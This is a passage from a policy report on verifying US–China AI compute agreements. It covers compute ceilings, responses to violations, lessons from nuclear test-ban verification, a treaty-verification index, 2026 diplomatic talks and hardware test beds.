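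A lower ceiling could make matters worse. If both sides could use only 50 units, the first state could no longer protect all 9 of its networks, because that takes 90 units. Its rival could still attack all of them, using only 9 units. How often real attacks take so many fewer units than defence depends on the software and the speed of repairs.

A ceiling would still limit the scale of the threat. In the example, a limit of 50 units means that nobody can attack more than 50 networks in a period. Notices of large runs and sudden rises in use would also give warning of a build-up before its results were ready. Both measures would help against a campaign that needed a large part of a country's computing, or a race to train ever larger models.

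These agreements would be much weaker against smaller attacks. The 100,000 chips could make about 15 million attempts at the simulated network attack in 90 days. If their owner moved 1 percent of its computing from civilian work to cyberattacks, it could make 150,000 attempts without changing its total computing use. It might need only one success against a power grid. A state could also look for flaws slowly over several years, keep them secret, and then use them all at once with very little computing.

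Harack, the Oxford report's lead author, suggests in *AI Verification* (2026) that states could go further and prove that their civilian computing does only civilian work. This would reveal a transfer to the army, but a verifier would have to check the jobs themselves, and Harack doubts that today's confidential computing would protect state secrets against a determined great power. Even then, it would be hard to tell defence from attack using the proof.

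An agreement about behaviour could fill part of this gap. Scher and colleagues describe a path whose first stage includes a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. A breach could do noticeable damage even if it used little computing, but as with other limits on behaviour, the evidence would come only afterwards.

### Responses to a violation

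The response to a suspected violation has to fit both the agreement and the strength of the evidence. If a state reported a false yearly total, its rival could stop sharing its own totals. This is a small penalty, but the state would usually gain little from the lie. Under an agreement that sets a ceiling on use, the rival should first ask questions about a suspicious reading.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out a sequence for serious cases. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation fails, the council can order an inspection, with at most 20 a year in any one country. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The draft treats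 these actions as a last resort and requires any state that takes one to explain publicly what would end it.

This process has a serious weakness: the United States and China, the two main rivals, could each block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself, because they are the council's only initial members and its decisions need both votes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft does let a state with credible evidence take protective action without the council's approval, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. That promise would be worth little between two nuclear powers if missiles had just hit a data centre.

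States could build a less violent response into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's monitored chips, and hardware that would stop working unless several parties kept renewing its licence. A shutdown could take effect within the breakout time, whereas sanctions might take months to have an effect. But such mechanisms would also let a rival disrupt hospitals and banks that depended on the same chips, so governments would be reluctant to accept them.

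A state could also leave openly. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect dangerous projects in countries that never join. That control would restrict large training runs much more than it would restrict running a downloadable model on a few chips a country already owns.

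## How close are governments to accepting such checks?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases, but they could also use their visits to spy. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive checks.

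Suppose instruments record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. Three visits would give them a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would give them a 55 percent chance. Scientists can calculate these chances, but whether either is high enough depends on how much harm a government expects from missed tests. A government that expects little harm from a few might accept 28 percent, while one that expects a decisive new weapon might reject 55.

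### What counts as adequate

Daley takes the general lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have known detection limits, false alarms have measurable rates and evasion takes resources. Within that range, politicians decide how much risk to accept.

They can also exploit real uncertainty. Setting off a nuclear bomb in a large enough underground cavity weakens the tremor, which makes the test harder to detect. Nobody knew how practical this was, because it depended on the geology, the construction work and the other traces a cheater would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what a cheater would lose if caught. Both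 sides made technical claims, but neither could derive its preferred standard of verification from the science.

Measurements of AI use are similarly open to dispute. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the most hidden work a power meter could miss is between 41 and 116 percent of a chip's capacity. Senators who opposed a treaty would quote the higher figure, and supporters would quote the lower. Daley expects the same argument over how large an undeclared training run a verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

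### Daley's feedback loop

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement sets no ceiling. Its purpose is to warn each side of what the other is doing, which he considers a weaker bargain than a limit but still a useful one. He assumes that both governments want such warning, and argues that the agreement could fail even then:

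1. The inspected state fears that monitoring will reveal more than compliance, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the other state is less sure that its rival is complying.
3. Politicians, security officials and agencies whose consent the agreement needs use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

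Daley starts from the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model and adds that better AI worsens it. A rival could use a series of totals to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips to infer how reliable a country's computing is. It could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and power readings. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better software, so the inspected state has to consider what future systems might infer. More capable monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

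Daley does not show how strong this effect is, and better technology can also have the opposite effect, as spy satellites did for the missile treaties of the 1970s. The loop starts only when the verifier needs data that the inspected state controls, so it should be weak for finding large data centres and strong for measuring what happens inside them. It would probably be stronger for counting everyday AI use than in Daley's own example, because the verifier would need continuous data on all work instead of notices of a few large runs.

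### Ways to slow the loop

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the designers of a monitoring system to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before anyone used the system, experts would test how much information it leaked when questioned repeatedly and when combined with other data. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state across a whole agreement. Filterability also couldn't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

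He would also have experts test claims about cheating before those claims could derail a treaty. The parties would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who paid for each test, and have independent teams repeat it. A panel would handle the most sensitive tests, and the governments would have to trust it for any of this to help. It would publish its conclusions and margins of error but not its methods, because cheaters could use them to evade detection.

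His third proposal is to start joint testing before governments settle their positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built these methods into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 despite this long technical preparation. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter testing cycles, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. He expects his measures to slow the loop without stopping it.

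### A comparison of 31 treaties

If adequacy is partly political, politics should also affect how strictly treaties are verified. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure this with a database of 31 arms control agreements at Uppsala University. They gave each agreement a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
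- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- provisions for states' own monitoring, such as satellites

The first two features have a weight of 2.0, the next two 1.5, and the last two less. An online tool lets readers change the weights.

| Agreement | Score | Parties |
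|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 | Two at signature |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 | Two |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | 53.74 | Two at signature |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 | Iran and six powers |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 | Many |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Many |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 | Many |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 | Many |

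Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. But START I scored almost 40 points higher than the Biological Weapons Convention, although both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks from each other.

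This explanation is plausible, but the index can't establish it. None of the six features measures symmetry, so Wan and colleagues infer its role from the kinds of agreement that score well. The top three agreements all limited nuclear missiles and began as deals between the same two rivals. Missiles in fixed silos are also unusually easy to count, so the type of weapon could explain much of the difference. The fourth agreement fits the explanation poorly, because Iran accepted inspections that the six powers did not accept in return.

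The database also contains only agreements that states concluded. A fair test would rate the symmetry of each negotiation separately and include failures such as the 1963 talks on a complete test ban, where the two governments were fairly evenly matched but still did not agree on inspections.

Some of the index's scores are surprising. The Antarctic Treaty lets observers visit any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no routine inspections. Wan and colleagues built the index during a two-day workshop in April 2026, so it is best treated as a first attempt.

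For AI, they expect governments to accept reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to models and data. Yearly totals and notices of large runs fit that expectation better than a strict ceiling on use.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments are not close to accepting even these modest checks. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not to count or inspect anything.

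At their May summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Both governments confirmed it in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which describe talks about "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

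Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the US and China could use an AI alert channel without trusting each other, as long as they recognised that they shared some vulnerabilities (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The article also recalls a poor precedent from 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

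Even with a working channel, governments can share only what they know. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack the technical skill to assess advanced models. A government that doesn't receive incident reports from its own companies would have even more trouble declaring its country's total AI use.

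The next summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

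Neither government has explained which operations count as major, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. They also haven't said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The understanding extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

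Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the summit, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Before the trip, Bessent had said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange might show what a model can do, but not how much it is used.

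Military contacts have grown at the same time. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports two working-group meetings in November, one on crisis communication and one on unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum about preventing accidents has progressed slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for a fourth time.

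In the United States, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. It commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but Delo reports that it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadlines.

None of these steps verifies how much AI is used. In the dialogue and the incident channel, each side shares only the information it chooses to. The understanding on military AI concerns who makes a decision, and the accord concerns safety work inside companies. Even the American rule on remote access to chips, which China opposes, limits capacity rather than use.

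### Research and test beds

Researchers are preparing methods that governments have not yet asked to use. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors. In it, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific, checkable claims. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by these names, an audit would belong to the first, a zero-knowledge proof to the second, and a network tap or power meter to the third. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussion with public authorities and industry.

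Such joint work could reveal secrets or speed up dangerous research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that research on verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation despite these risks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests exchanging methods of testing models for dangerous abilities and holding unofficial meetings on less sensitive subjects.

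Some of the equipment already exists in test form. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. This is close to the independent testing that Daley wants, but the description comes from the firms themselves and gives no results.

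Amodo proposes checking, among other claims, whether chips are running only inference and whether a data centre is using a particular approved model. A verifier could confirm both without learning how much work the chips did. Measuring capability consumption would also require a reliable count of that work.

Joint tests of measurement have an encouraging precedent in nuclear history. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they brought it into force only in 1990, after agreeing on new verification rules. No comparable official experiment on AI chips has taken place. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that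 the tools are not ready to deploy and that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down.

### Political objections

Monitoring AI use could become surveillance, since the same chips may handle military plans, medical questions and private conversations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that people dispute compute rules for general-purpose AI because of their effects on privacy, innovation, competitiveness and the distribution of power. It proposes monitoring only military AI, which would spare most civilian users but bring back the problem of separating military from civilian computing. Counting total compute would also protect private conversations, if the verifier can confirm the total without reading them.

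Companies also worry about commercial secrets. Amodo proposes letting outsiders check a narrow set of claims while the company withholds its model weights, training data and customer data. The confidentiality methods described earlier could help with this, but they would not hide what the totals themselves reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop verification before technical limits do. Developers also give outsiders little access in their own countries. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that neither Chinese nor American rules give an independent evaluator continuing access while a company trains a model.

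A body that can inspect or shut down data centres would have a great deal of power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification mechanisms. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, advise against creating any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They still favour developing verification technology, because having the tools does not commit a government to using them. Joint control by Washington and Beijing, as in Daley's proposal, would keep either from running the system alone. Joint control would do less to reassure other countries, whose data centres the two might want to inspect.

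The country that is ahead may refuse checks for a different reason, which is to protect its lead. Daley writes that if a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to join even a system of mutual warnings. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President Vance's doubt about pausing dangerous AI development when China might carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the current one, the United States will never feel safe enough to slow down.

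Qian attributes much of this reluctance to exaggerated fears about China's progress, which a reliable count of Chinese AI use might reduce. Daley replies that warnings don't require the leader to slow down, and that they become attractive when neither side can be sure its lead will last. Exchanging totals doesn't require the leader to slow down either, so it would set the leader back less than a pause would. But the other side would also learn how far behind it was, and might build faster in response.
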